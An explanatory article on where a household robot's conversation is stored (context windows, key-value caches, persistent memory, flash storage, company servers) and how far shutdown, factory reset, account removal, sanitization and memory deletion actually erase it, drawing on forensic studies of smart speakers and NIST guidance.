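# Can a robot be switched off or reset to erase a conversation? Machine memory, deletion and shutdown

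## Where a robot keeps a conversation

A robot that can hold a conversation usually relies on a language model, a program that is trained on text and produces a reply from the text it receives. The same words also pass through a microphone, speech-recognition software, the robot's storage and very often a company's servers, and each of these may keep a copy.

Switching a robot off clears its working memory, which holds data only while the power is on. A reset deletes only the data its designers built it to delete, which is rarely every copy. Records on a company's servers remain after a shutdown, and also after a reset unless the maker designed it to delete them.

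In an invented example, a householder tells her home robot her alarm code, 4417, on a Monday evening and later wants the conversation erased. By the end of that evening, the code may exist in nine or ten places.

### From the microphone to the reply

A robot first stores a conversation as sound. Software that waits for a wake word needs the last few seconds of audio, and it usually keeps them in an audio buffer, a small stretch of working memory in which new sound soon overwrites old. A five-second sentence takes up 160,000 bytes at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, a common format for speech recognition. Some products also save the recording as a file or send it to a server for recognition, and that copy lasts until a person or a program deletes it.

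Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, where the code is four characters of text that software can search, copy and forward far more easily than a recording. The robot's software puts the transcript into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can use when it produces a reply. The window also holds earlier turns of the conversation and material the householder never sees, such as the maker's instructions, descriptions of the robot's tools and any notes about her that the software has fetched. As the model processes all this, it builds a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results in fast memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word.

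If the robot then answers "I have noted 4417", the conversation contains the code twice.

The system also makes other copies of the conversation. The robot's own storage may hold transcripts, diagnostic logs and crash reports. An assistant with persistent memory, meaning records outside the model that software adds to its context in later conversations, may save the code as a fact about the household. If the model runs on a company's computers, the servers handling the request may log it, and routine backups copy the logs. The company may also select conversations to train a later model, which is the only way 4417 could enter a model's weights.

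### Why the model itself retains nothing

Weights are the numbers inside a trained model. Training sets them, and a conversation normally doesn't change them. To produce a reply, the computer uses the weights and the text in the context window to calculate a likely next token (a word or a piece of one), adds that token to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a study of deletion in chat assistants, likewise states as a premise that a language model on its own has no persistent state and that users' messages do not update its parameters (another word for weights).

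Commercial services work this way too. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. This repetition produces the continuity that a user notices. Suppose the householder next asks whether the back door is locked. The software sends the maker's instructions, her sentence with the code, the robot's first reply and the new question. One turn later it sends all of that again, with the second reply and the third question added. After twenty turns, it has sent the code to the model twenty times. If the software leaves the opening exchange out of the twenty-first request, the model has no record of 4417 unless a later message repeats it.

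The model depends on the conversation text that is resent to it. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. The model then continues from the invented reply because it has no record of its own to compare it with.

Companies also offer to resend the conversation for developers. OpenAI lets a developer create a conversation object, a stored history with its own identifier, and pass that identifier instead of the whole text. A developer can also chain each request to the previous response. Either way, OpenAI's servers store the transcript and the model does not change. OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain as input.

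Persistent memory adds a second source of old text. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, a study of deletion requests, write the whole arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π(uₜ, Wₜ, R(Mₜ, uₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = WRITE(Mₜ, Wₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

When the user sends message uₜ at turn t, a retrieval step R picks out the relevant records from the persistent memory Mₜ. The language model π, whose weights are frozen, generates the reply aₜ from the message, those records and the working context Wₜ, which holds the recent turns of the current session. A write step then updates the persistent memory.

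On Monday, uₜ is the sentence containing the code. Retrieval finds nothing useful, the model produces an acknowledgement, and the write step saves a record such as "alarm code: 4417". On Thursday, the householder starts a new session and asks the robot to disarm the alarm. The working context no longer holds Monday's conversation, but retrieval returns the saved record and the software places it in the window. The model then produces the right digits, although its weights have not changed. Because the write step in the second equation also takes the reply as an input, the memory software has a second chance to save the code if the robot repeats it aloud.

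### Notes that outlast the session

A larger context window improves recall within a session, but nothing automatically carries its contents into the next, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. They list several ways a record can enter long-term memory: the user may ask for it, software may summarise the dialogue unprompted, the system may record something it observes in its surroundings, or another agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools or a body over many steps) may share it. The householder could therefore find 4417 in the robot's memory without having asked the robot to remember it.

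Current assistants differ in what they save. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all offer to keep past conversations, as Ohrimenko describes, and ChatGPT and Copilot can also store preferences and other details that seem relevant to later use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, simply keeps notes from earlier sessions in a file called MEMORY.md. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, into the context of a conversation. If a household robot worked the same way and the alarm code was in the loaded part of its file, the model would receive the code at the start of every session, even when it was irrelevant.

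Some memory systems hold the same information in several forms at once, which Xie and colleagues list as raw turns, extracted facts and compressed notes. The facts and notes are derived memory, meaning the system made them from what a person said, and they can spread further than the original sentence. Not every design stores its memory as text. In MemT-1.0, a system described by Lin and colleagues, each update changes a matrix of numbers while the trained weights stay fixed. The owner of a robot with this kind of memory could not find 4417 by searching for it in a file.

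### The size and place of the key-value cache

For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value. Later tokens compare themselves with the keys to find relevant earlier text, and draw on the corresponding values. The cache keeps both. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × tokens × bytes per number

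The factor of two accounts for keys and values, and each layer has several parallel sets of them, called key-value heads. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 dimensions per head, and it commonly uses two bytes per number. One token therefore needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A conversation of 10,000 tokens, roughly an hour of steady speech, needs about 1.3 gigabytes. A ten-token sentence with the alarm code takes about 1.3 megabytes in the cache, compared with a few dozen bytes as text. Larger models need more memory per token. By Singh's figures, Llama-3-70B uses 327,680 bytes per token, and a single sequence of 128,000 tokens fills 42 gigabytes.

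Fast memory is expensive, so operators have good reason to clear a cache once it is no longer useful. But keeping it for a while saves computation when the same text comes up again. Singh describes systems that move caches from the accelerator (the chip that runs the model) to ordinary memory or to NVMe drives, a type of solid-state storage. These drives hold their contents without power, so a cache stored on one remains after the machine is switched off.

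OpenAI's guide to prompt caching describes how the company reuses saved states when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. For GPT-5.6 and later models, the default minimum lifetime of an entry is 30 minutes. Developers can choose 12 hours instead, and OpenAI may keep entries longer than the minimum. Entries for some older models can be kept for up to 24 hours. On the newer models, caching begins at 1,024 tokens, a length that a robot's standing instructions and tool descriptions could reach before anyone speaks to it. The cache holds numbers computed from the text, not the text itself, and OpenAI may keep them encrypted in storage local to the processors.

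Numbers of this kind can still reveal information. OpenAI's guide mentions cache-hit probing, in which someone submits candidate prompts and watches for cache hits to learn whether matching text has been processed before. It recommends a separate cache key for each customer. A robot maker that served all its households through one account without such keys would remain vulnerable to this probing, though the prober would have to reproduce all the text before the code as well as the code itself.

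Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, propose keeping the cache as a long-term memory for personal assistants. Their design would save each session's text and cache, and reload both when the user asks about the past. They calculate that someone who produces 30,000 tokens a day would accumulate between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes of cache a year, depending on the model, compared with about 49 megabytes of text. The text remains the master copy, and the system can rebuild a lost cache from it. Nobody has yet measured how well the design answers questions. If a robot maker adopted it, a householder would have two lasting copies of each session to delete, the text and the cache, instead of only a transcript.

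### What a long conversation loses

The context window is finite, and a user may mistake its limits for forgetting. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory" and lists its size as one million tokens for most current Claude models. At 10,000 tokens an hour, that would hold about a hundred hours of talk. A robot fills it sooner, because instructions, tool results, images and the model's own output all count towards the limit. When the window is full, a chat application may drop the oldest material first.

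Text can also lose its effect while it is still inside the window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, which it calls context rot, and Ohrimenko points to studies in which models neglected information in the middle of a long context. *ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview are among the models that lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points to 5.8 over the same range, and most of that drop had occurred by 256,000 tokens.

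Length is only part of the difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports tests of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and other models on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens and on tasks of up to 365,000 tokens from an older benchmark. Several models did well on the basic versions, but all of them scored much lower as the tasks became harder. Companies have since released stronger models, so the exact scores will become outdated. For the householder, the results mean that a robot may fail to find her code in a long conversation even though the code is still in the text.

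Many systems avoid the limit by compaction, which replaces the older conversation with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the usual trigger as the conversation reaching a chosen fraction of the model's limit. If the trigger were 80% of a one-million-token limit, the system would summarise at 800,000 tokens and continue from the shorter version.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that compaction discards specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. *KVMem* (2026) explains that the model cannot recover them afterwards because two different histories can yield the same summary. Suppose one householder's alarm code is 4417 and another's is 4471. If both summaries record only that "the user gave the robot her alarm code", the model receives identical text in both cases and cannot tell which code the user gave. A longer summary makes such a loss less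 likely but uses more of the window.

Instructions can disappear in the same way. If the householder had added "never say the code aloud when visitors are here", that rule might exist only in the context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, notes that an agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files, but loses any rule that the summary leaves out. The study also tested a "lossless" variant that wrote the old context to a file on disk before each compaction, but neither this nor any other strategy consistently beat the default summary. The variant is also worse for privacy, because it leaves another full copy of the conversation.

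Persistent memory loses details too. Kfir and Kfir cite a comparison on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, in which GPT-4o scored 0.918 when it read the full history. ChatGPT scored 0.577 with the same model and its own memory feature, and the assistant Coze scored 0.330. ChatGPT often altered facts when it compressed the history, while most of Coze's errors came from failing to record information. The comparison covers 97 questions and an old model, and it does not isolate the cause of the gap. Zep, a company that sells a memory system, reported that retrieval scored higher than reading the full history in its own test.

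None of these losses reliably erases anything. Ohrimenko shows why with a model that receives only the last five messages of a conversation. A user's statement that she lives in Paris drops out of those five messages, but an earlier reply that drew on it is still among them, and the model's next answer reveals the location again. The alarm code could persist in the same way if the robot repeated it when acknowledging the householder's sentence, then again in a later reminder. The user may also be unable to check a compacted history. OpenAI returns its compacted state as an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so a householder who obtained it could not tell whether it contained her code.

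### On-board and remote models

The location of these copies depends largely on where the model runs. Llama-3-8B at two bytes per weight needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights, plus the 1.3 gigabytes of cache for an hour of talk. A capable computer inside a robot can hold that. Llama-3-70B needs 140 gigabytes, which Singh notes is more than the 80 gigabytes of a single data-centre accelerator. A maker that wants the abilities of a large model will therefore usually send the conversation to a remote one. Mixed designs make sense for a robot, with wake-word detection and balance handled on board because a network delay could be harmful there, and conversation handled elsewhere.

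When the model runs on board the robot, the transcript, context window, cache and memory file can all stay inside the machine. Whether they do depends on the maker's software, because a robot that works without a network may still upload logs or back up its memory when it next connects. Talking to the robot while it is disconnected can help show where the model runs, but not whether the robot will upload data later.

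When a robot uses a remote model, the conversation also reaches at least one other party. If the robot's maker uses OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI by default saves each response object for 30 days, while conversation objects and the items in them have no such limit. The maker can switch off the storage of responses with one setting. Anthropic offers, as a trial feature, threads that keep a conversation on its servers. These expire five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes them within an hour of last use. The householder may have no account with the model company and no page that shows these settings, so she depends on the maker's choices and any controls the maker gives her.

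For a typical home robot, the copies of Monday's conversation and the parties who control them look like this:

| Copy | What it holds of the code | Location | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio buffer | A few seconds of sound | Robot's working memory | Maker, through the robot's software |
| Saved recording, if any | The full sentence as sound | Robot's storage or a speech server | Maker or speech provider; householder where a setting exists |
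| Transcript and context window | The sentence as text, sent again at each turn | Working memory of the robot and of the computer that runs the model | Maker, whose software selects the text to send |
| Key-value cache | Numbers computed from the text | Accelerator memory, sometimes solid-state storage | Whoever runs the model |
| Files on the robot | Transcripts, logs, crash reports | Robot's storage | Householder has the device; maker controls access to the files |
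| Persistent memory | The sentence, a fact or a note | Robot's storage or the maker's servers | Maker; householder through a memory menu, if there is one |
| Server records and logs | Requests and replies as text | Servers of the maker and the model company | Each company for its own servers |
| Backups | Older copies of stored records | Company or cloud storage | The company that made the backup |
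| Training data, if the company uses the conversation | The text, and possibly traces in a later model's weights | Company's training systems | The company that trains the model |

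## Switching off and resetting the robot itself

The householder physically controls only one of these places, the robot in her hallway. Switching it off or resetting it mainly affects the copies inside it.

Her options range from putting the robot to sleep to destroying its storage. The table shows what each one usually does, although designs differ. The last column covers flash memory, the chips where most such devices keep their files, because they often still contain text that the software has deleted.

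| Action | Working memory | Saved transcripts, logs and notes | Deleted text left in flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Stays | Stay | Stays |
| Restart | Programs start empty, but old contents can remain until new data overwrites them | Stay | Stays |
| Power off | Fades, usually in under a minute | Stay | Stays |
| New conversation | Old turns leave the context window | Stay | Stays |
| Factory reset | Same as a restart | Only those the maker included in the reset go | Often stays, unless the maker encrypts the storage |
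| Certified wiping | Goes once the power is off | Go | Goes, if the wiping reaches the whole chip |
| Destruction | Goes | Go | Goes, if no readable piece of the chip is left |

### Sleep, restart and power-off

Sleep mode stops most of the processor's work but keeps the working memory powered, so the robot can resume where it stopped. Monday's conversation, including the code, stays in that memory. A robot on its charging dock with a dark screen may only be asleep, and an owner who wants it off has to use the full shutdown described in the manual.

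After a restart, the robot's programs begin with an empty context, but old data can remain in the memory chips. The chips may never lose power during the restart, and the start-up software overwrites only part of them.

Switching off a robot makes the contents of its ordinary working memory decay. This memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the robot has to recharge every cell at intervals measured in milliseconds. Without power the recharging stops, and each cell drifts to a fixed 0 or 1 that depends on its wiring.

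In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how long computer memory keeps its contents without recharging. They filled parts of the memory in six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with a random-looking pattern. After leaving it without recharging for a set time, they read it back and counted the wrong bits. Half the bits in the pattern were ones, so an error rate of about 50% meant a complete loss. At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the machine that lost its data fastest took about 2.5 seconds to lose everything, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. Newer memory tended to decay sooner than older memory.

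Cold greatly slows the leak. The researchers sprayed the chips with upside-down cans of compressed-air duster, which cooled them to about −50 °C. A 2006 laptop whose memory had decayed completely after 40 seconds at operating temperature had errors in only 0.025% of its bits after the same time at −50 °C. Even after ten minutes without power, the cooled chips had typically lost fewer than 1% of their bits. If errors occurred independently, a four-character alarm code, 32 bits long, would survive a 1% loss intact about 72% of the time. The team also removed a module from the oldest machine and kept it in liquid nitrogen for an hour, after which only 0.17% of its bits had changed.

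Halderman and colleagues used these measurements to develop what are now called cold-boot attacks. The simplest restarts the machine with a tiny program that copies whatever is still in memory. A stronger version briefly cuts the power first, so the operating system can't wipe the memory as it shuts down. In the strongest, the attacker moves the memory chips to another computer. Start-up software did little to hinder the attacks on most of the tested systems because it overwrote only a few megabytes, but on some machines, mainly high-end desktops and servers, it cleared all the memory.

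A minute or two without power at room temperature should be enough to empty a robot's working memory. The attacks are also harder on many small devices than they were on a laptop from 2006, because makers commonly solder the memory to the circuit board and a device may start only programs that carry the maker's digital signature.

AMD and Intel have since introduced processors that can encrypt data on its way to the DRAM, using a key that the processor generates at start-up and stores internally. Moving the memory chips to another computer or restarting the machine leaves the data unreadable, because the other computer lacks the key and a restart replaces it. The encryption doesn't hide the conversation from software on the running machine, which receives the text already decrypted. A household robot with an inexpensive processor may not have memory encryption.

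Switching off doesn't necessarily end the conversation, either. The software can reload a saved transcript at the next start and continue from the householder's last sentence. When the householder starts a new conversation, the software stops sending the old turns to the model. If the model runs on board, this also frees the memory that held the key-value cache. But the old transcript may still be in the robot's history, and the note in persistent memory remains.

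### Why deleted text stays in flash

To get rid of the transcript and the note, the householder has to delete files. On most devices, the file system then removes the entry that records where the text is stored and marks the space as free. The text itself stays until something erases it. On an old magnetic disk, new data written to the same spot would replace the text, but flash memory works differently.

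A flash chip writes data in pages but can erase it only in blocks, which are much larger. *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices* (Giese and Noubir, 2021) describes a chip common in Amazon's small smart speaker. Each page holds 9,040 bytes, and each block has 256 pages, or about 2.3 megabytes. To change four digits in place, the chip's controller would have to copy the rest of the block elsewhere, erase the whole block and write everything back. Blocks also wear out, and are typically rated for 100,000 writes.

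The controller avoids both problems by writing the new version to an empty page and marking the old page as invalid. This practice, called wear levelling, spreads the writing evenly over the chip. A background process called garbage collection erases blocks of invalid pages later, at a time the owner can't predict.

If the householder changes the alarm code in the robot's note from 4417 to 0000, the robot and any other program that reads the file will show 0000, but the page with 4417 is still in the chip. The robot's software can't reach that page because the controller presents only current data, but someone who removes the chip and reads it directly can. Filling the storage with junk data isn't guaranteed to overwrite the old code, because the controller also keeps space in reserve that ordinary software can't address.

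Giese and Noubir tested how long such leftovers last. They copied the storage of an Echo Dot to new chips and planted a recognisable 310-byte pattern, about the size of a Wi-Fi settings file, in 200 files. They then edited half of these files to imitate settings that change over time. Next, they formatted the data area, as a factory reset would, and wrote random data in rounds of 200 megabytes, with 15 idle minutes between rounds. The patterns persisted in the flash for a long time, and the edited files especially left multiple copies behind. Garbage collection erased more blocks over hours of idling, but not reliably. An owner who resets a device, unplugs it at once and posts it to a buyer gives garbage collection almost no time to run.

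### What a factory reset left on used smart speakers

The same researchers, Giese and Noubir of Northeastern University in Boston, bought 86 used Echo Dots between July 2019 and November 2020, from flea markets and from private sellers on eBay in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Most previous owners had not reset their devices. Giese and Noubir put the share at 61%, but their breakdown by source adds up to 57 devices not reset (66%), 24 reset and five apparently unused.

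All 13 speakers sold as broken still held their data. In most of them, only the power supply or its connector had failed, which prevented the owner from running a reset but left the storage intact.

Some owners may have mistakenly believed they had reset the device. Resetting a third-generation Echo Dot requires holding a button for 25 seconds, but after 10 to 15 seconds the light ring turns orange and the speaker enters a Wi-Fi setup mode that looks like a completed reset. Letting go at that point erases nothing, and the speaker rejoins the home network the next time it starts. The researchers report that they also mistook this mode for a completed reset.

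A proper reset didn't erase all the data in the flash memory either. When Giese and Noubir removed the chips from the reset speakers and read them directly, they found traces of the previous owners' data. To protect those owners, they used a script to search for Wi-Fi credentials and owner details, and saved the number of finds, the network names and the hardware addresses, but no passwords or owners' names. They could look more closely at six new speakers that they had set up themselves and used for several weeks. On those chips, they found the account holder's name and between 22 and 37 copies of the Wi-Fi settings. The researchers concluded that all previous passwords and access tokens, the strings that let a device into an account, remain in the flash memory after a factory reset.

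The researchers didn't look for recordings or transcripts of speech, so the study can't show whether an Echo Dot would retain a spoken alarm code. But the leftover data came from the way its flash memory handles any file, so a robot that saved transcripts on the same kind of unencrypted storage would leave them behind too.

Recovering the data takes some skill. The researchers needed 20 to 30 minutes per speaker to remove the chip and prepare it for reading, plus time to copy the data, and they had to work out how the controller scrambled what it stored. Speakers that hadn't been reset took far less effort, because the researchers could read the chip in place with tools costing under $100.

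Amazon reproduced the findings and confirmed that newer models had the same weakness. In a statement to Gizmodo, the company recommended that customers deregister and reset devices before disposing of them, and said it was working on "additional mitigations". It also said that nobody could retrieve account passwords or payment card details from the memory because the device doesn't store them. The study's concern was broader, since Wi-Fi passwords and access tokens are sensitive too. The public vulnerability entry, which the security company Intruder reproduces, covers Echo Dots up to 2 July 2021 and rates the flaw as medium, at 4.2 out of 10. An attacker must have the device and carry out a series of complex steps.

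It is unclear how much Amazon has changed since then. Hackaday's *Squeezing Secrets Out of an Amazon Echo Dot* (2023) describes a hobbyist who adapted an exploit for an older Amazon device. By applying tin foil to a component on the flash chip's power supply, he made the speaker release its entire file system, including Wi-Fi passwords in plain text. His speaker may have been an old one, so the result doesn't show how current models store their data.

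### Files that the reset skipped

Wear levelling explains why some data survives a reset, but other data survives because the reset never touched it. In *Dial M for Mixer*, Eichhorn and Freiling (2025) found such data on a Thermomix TM6, a networked kitchen machine made by the German company Vorwerk. They put a new machine through twelve sets of actions, including joining a Wi-Fi network, cooking from a recipe, kneading dough and, finally, a factory reset. After each set, they copied the storage and compared it with the previous copy.

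The reset overwrote the settings and deleted a few usage records, but it left the system log and most of the machine's activity logs in place. From these files, the researchers could read when someone had switched the machine on, the temperatures and speeds they had chosen, the full text of recipes and the names of earlier Wi-Fi networks. They needed an X-ray image of the circuit board to find the contacts for reading the storage, but once they had connected to it, they found the logs as ordinary, complete files. Vorwerk acknowledged the findings. The researchers tested only one machine and didn't examine its successor, the TM7.

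A Thermomix doesn't hold conversations, but in a robot that does, the equivalent log could contain each sentence the speech recogniser produced. If the maker's reset cleared the settings and the memory notes but not the diagnostic logs, 4417 would remain there in readable text.

Evidence from a talking robot is scarcer. *Forensic Investigation of Humanoid Social Robot* (Iqbal, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) examined Zenbo, a small wheeled home robot that runs Android and is made by the Taiwanese company ASUS. The researchers reset the robot, copied its files, used its functions for two weeks, then copied the files again and compared the two sets. They found standard lists of commands, which they first mistook for a record of the user's voice commands. These lists come with the robot and are present even after a reset. The researchers did not find the commands people had spoken in any of the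 files they could reach.

Zenbo did keep its own replies to voice commands, in one text file per day. If the householder had told a Zenbo her alarm code and it had replied "I have noted 4417", the code would have been in that day's file, even though the robot had kept no record of her own sentence. Someone who searched only for recordings of her voice would have missed it.

Iqbal and colleagues examined the robot through an ordinary USB connection with Android's debugging mode switched on, without removing chips or looking for deleted files. Their study shows where a social robot may keep a conversation, but they didn't test whether a reset removes it. Zenbo has a screen lock like a tablet's, but using it disables the mode in which the robot shows facial expressions and talks to people, so owners have a reason to leave the lock off.

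### Clear, purge and destroy

Whether a reset is good enough depends on who might try to recover the data, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases its guidance on that question. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88, Revision 2; Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current version, which replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. In it, sanitization means making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort.

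Chandramouli and Hibbard define three levels in their public draft of July 2025. Clearing a device means using software commands on every storage location the user can address, which protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface. Purging it makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but leaves the storage potentially reusable. Destroying it gives the same protection and also leaves the storage unable to hold data again.

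A factory reset normally counts as clearing. Where a device offers nothing better, the draft accepts a reset that only deletes file pointers, as long as the user interface doesn't help recover the data. The Echo Dot's reset could meet that standard even though two researchers recovered data afterwards, because they had to remove the chip to do it. An owner whose robot has listened to her household for three years may want more thorough deletion than clearing provides.

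Organisations used to overwrite magnetic disks with set patterns in as many as 39 passes. The draft tells them to stop making so many passes because the extra ones add very little protection. On flash, overwriting may miss the spare cells and old pages altogether. Disks and tapes were also traditionally wiped with a strong magnetic field, but the draft says never to rely on this alone for flash.

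Purging flash memory requires a command that reaches the whole chip. The storage standard used by the Echo Dot's chips has included one, called Sanitize, since version 4.5. Every such chip that Giese and Noubir examined supported that version or a later one, but none of the devices used the command. The erasure takes time, blocks any other use of the storage while it runs, and stops partway if the owner unplugs the device. Even so, the researchers considered it an easy improvement for manufacturers to add to the factory reset.

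Certified wiping usually means that a specialist firm clears or purges the storage and records what it did. According to Blancco, which sells erasure software, a certificate under the new revision should include the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the wiping level and technique. Blancco also describes a sharper distinction between verification, which confirms that the operation finished, and validation, which confirms that the data has gone. A householder who pays for this service should check that the certificate states "purge" and that the wiping covered the robot's built-in storage. A removable memory card may be easier to wipe, but the conversation may not be on it.

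When storage has failed, or the data is too sensitive to leave any doubt, the remaining choice is to destroy the storage. Burning it to ash and melting it both qualify, but bending a chip or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can still read. The draft advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern chips store data so densely that a fragment may be worth reading. Someone has to remove the robot's battery first, since it is often a lithium one that can catch fire when crushed.

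### Erasing the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure removes the need to find every old page. It is quick enough for a factory reset, and the NIST draft lists it as a purging technique.

This has to begin when the robot is first started, long before the reset. The robot generates a random key and stores it in a protected part of its hardware. From then on, it encrypts everything it writes to flash and decrypts it on reading, so every stored copy of 4417 is scrambled, including the outdated copies that wear levelling leaves around the chip. At the reset, the robot destroys the key and generates a new one for the next owner. The old pages may stay in the flash for years, but nobody can read them. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

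Destroying a key of 16 or 32 bytes takes almost no time, far less than erasing a full chip. Encryption also protects the data on a broken robot that nobody can reset, as long as a thief can't get the key. Giese and Noubir recommended this approach to makers of smart speakers. Android already supported encrypting user data, and the researchers believed that Amazon could turn it on with a software update, even on speakers already in people's homes.

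The method fails if a copy of the key survives. A key stored in ordinary flash is subject to wear levelling, so deleting it may leave an old copy behind. A maker can burn the key into the processor instead, but then the reset can't change it, and anyone who later extracts it can decrypt the old data. Giese and Noubir preferred to keep the key in a secure area of the processor, where the reset can replace it. Destroying the key in the robot is also not enough if the maker keeps a backup on a server. The announcement of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* lists new advice on when keys managed outside the device are acceptable.

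Keys also pass through working memory while the device is running. Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for the AES cipher within a few seconds, even when 10% of the bits had decayed. Programs keep extra values calculated from the key, and the researchers used these to correct the errors. Leaving the robot switched off for a minute after the reset removes this risk under ordinary conditions.

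Encryption doesn't protect data that bypasses it. The Thermomix had several encrypted areas, but its settings and logs were on an unencrypted one. A robot could similarly encrypt its memory notes but write its crash reports in plain text. If the maker adds encryption in a later update, pages written before the update may remain readable.

If a device hasn't been reset, an attacker can use a flaw in its software to get its encrypted data, because the device still has the key and decrypts its own files. Giese and Noubir found this with a smart speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its storage was encrypted, so they couldn't get the data by reading the chip directly. They then used a flaw to install an older version of the speaker's software, which let them extract the keys and the data.

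An owner can't tell from the outside whether the device encrypts all user data and whether a factory reset destroys the key. The maker may state this in the documentation. If not, she has to assume that the reset only clears the device in NIST's sense. Some memory systems give each remembered item its own key, so that destroying one key makes only that item unreadable.

### Why the account comes first

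A robot can stay linked to its owner's account with the manufacturer after a reset. When an Echo Dot is online, a reset also cancels its registration with Amazon. If the owner resets it without a connection, for instance after moving house, the reset deletes the speaker's files but leaves it registered to her on Amazon's servers. Giese and Noubir point out that someone who restored the old credentials from the flash could reconnect the speaker to the previous owner's account.

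The researchers tested what someone could do with that access, using a speaker of their own that they hadn't reset. They took it to a different location and set up a Wi-Fi network with the name and password they had extracted from its storage. The speaker connected and answered "Alexa, who am I?" with the owner's name. The researchers could control smart-home devices and place orders through it. The owner received no email or app notification. The requests appeared in the activity history, but a voice command could delete them. The researchers could also work out the owner's address to within about 150 metres in a city by asking the speaker about nearby shops.

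Removing the robot from the account cancels its access but may leave every file on the device. The owner has to both do this and reset the robot, and the order can matter.

If the robot synchronises its notes with the maker's servers, a reset removes only the local copy. When the householder signs in again, the software may download "alarm code: 4417" again. Some services may also list conversations under the device that recorded them, which makes them harder to find once the device has been removed from the account. Deleting the history and saved memories is safer while the robot is still linked and online, so that the deletion can reach its local copy. She can then deregister the robot and reset it before disconnecting it from the network. If it is too broken to reset, she can still use her phone to remove it from the account, and change the alarm code so that any surviving copy of 4417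 is useless to a burglar.

Zenbo's companion app lets the owner type a sentence for the robot to speak. Iqbal and colleagues found a log of these sentences, with the time of each, in the app's database on the phone. Resetting the robot would not by itself delete this log, because it was stored on a separate device.

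## Deleting the notes and summaries an assistant makes

Before resetting the robot, the householder should delete Monday's conversation from its history and memory. Deleting only the sentence in which she gave the alarm code, 4417, may leave copies of the code, because the assistant has probably written its own notes by then and several of them may include it.

### How one sentence becomes several records

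Suppose a user tells her assistant a new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and saves the code as a separate fact. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If the user then deletes her message, the summary, the fact and the profile entry can still hold the code. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes an almost identical case.

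Ordinary memory software routinely produces such chains. When mem0, an open-source memory program for assistants, has a language model write new notes, it also shows the model related older ones, so notes give rise to further notes. Ameur and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, and in one test a small model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages.

The search index holds another copy of each record. Memory software usually searches by meaning, so it converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A person can't read 4417 in an embedding, but software can recover much of the original text from one. Popular indexes tend to mark a deleted embedding and skip it in searches, but leave its numbers in the file.

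OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes another source of notes, a background process that writes ChatGPT's memory from many past conversations. The process also revises old entries, so a planned trip to Singapore is recorded as a past one after its date passes. OpenAI began rolling out the current version in June 2026. If a robot worked this way, the householder could delete a note about her alarm and later find a new one in different words, because Monday's conversation would still be in the history.

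### Five kinds of deletion

An assistant may offer her several ways to delete, and each reaches different records.

| What she does | What it normally removes | Where 4417 can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant to forget the code | At most a saved memory | The conversation, other notes and her request, if she repeats the code in it |
| Deletes a saved memory | That one record | The conversation and any other notes made from it |
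| Deletes one message | That message | The assistant's replies, summaries and saved memories |
| Deletes the whole conversation | All its messages and replies | Saved memories, profile entries and other conversations |
| Wipes all memory | The assistant's notes | The conversations, from which the software may write new notes |

The companies' own help pages confirm most of these gaps. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a saved memory leaves any mention of the same information in past conversations, and deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring up a piece of information less often but doesn't delete its source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the memory summary but leaves the conversations, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the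 user turns memory back on.

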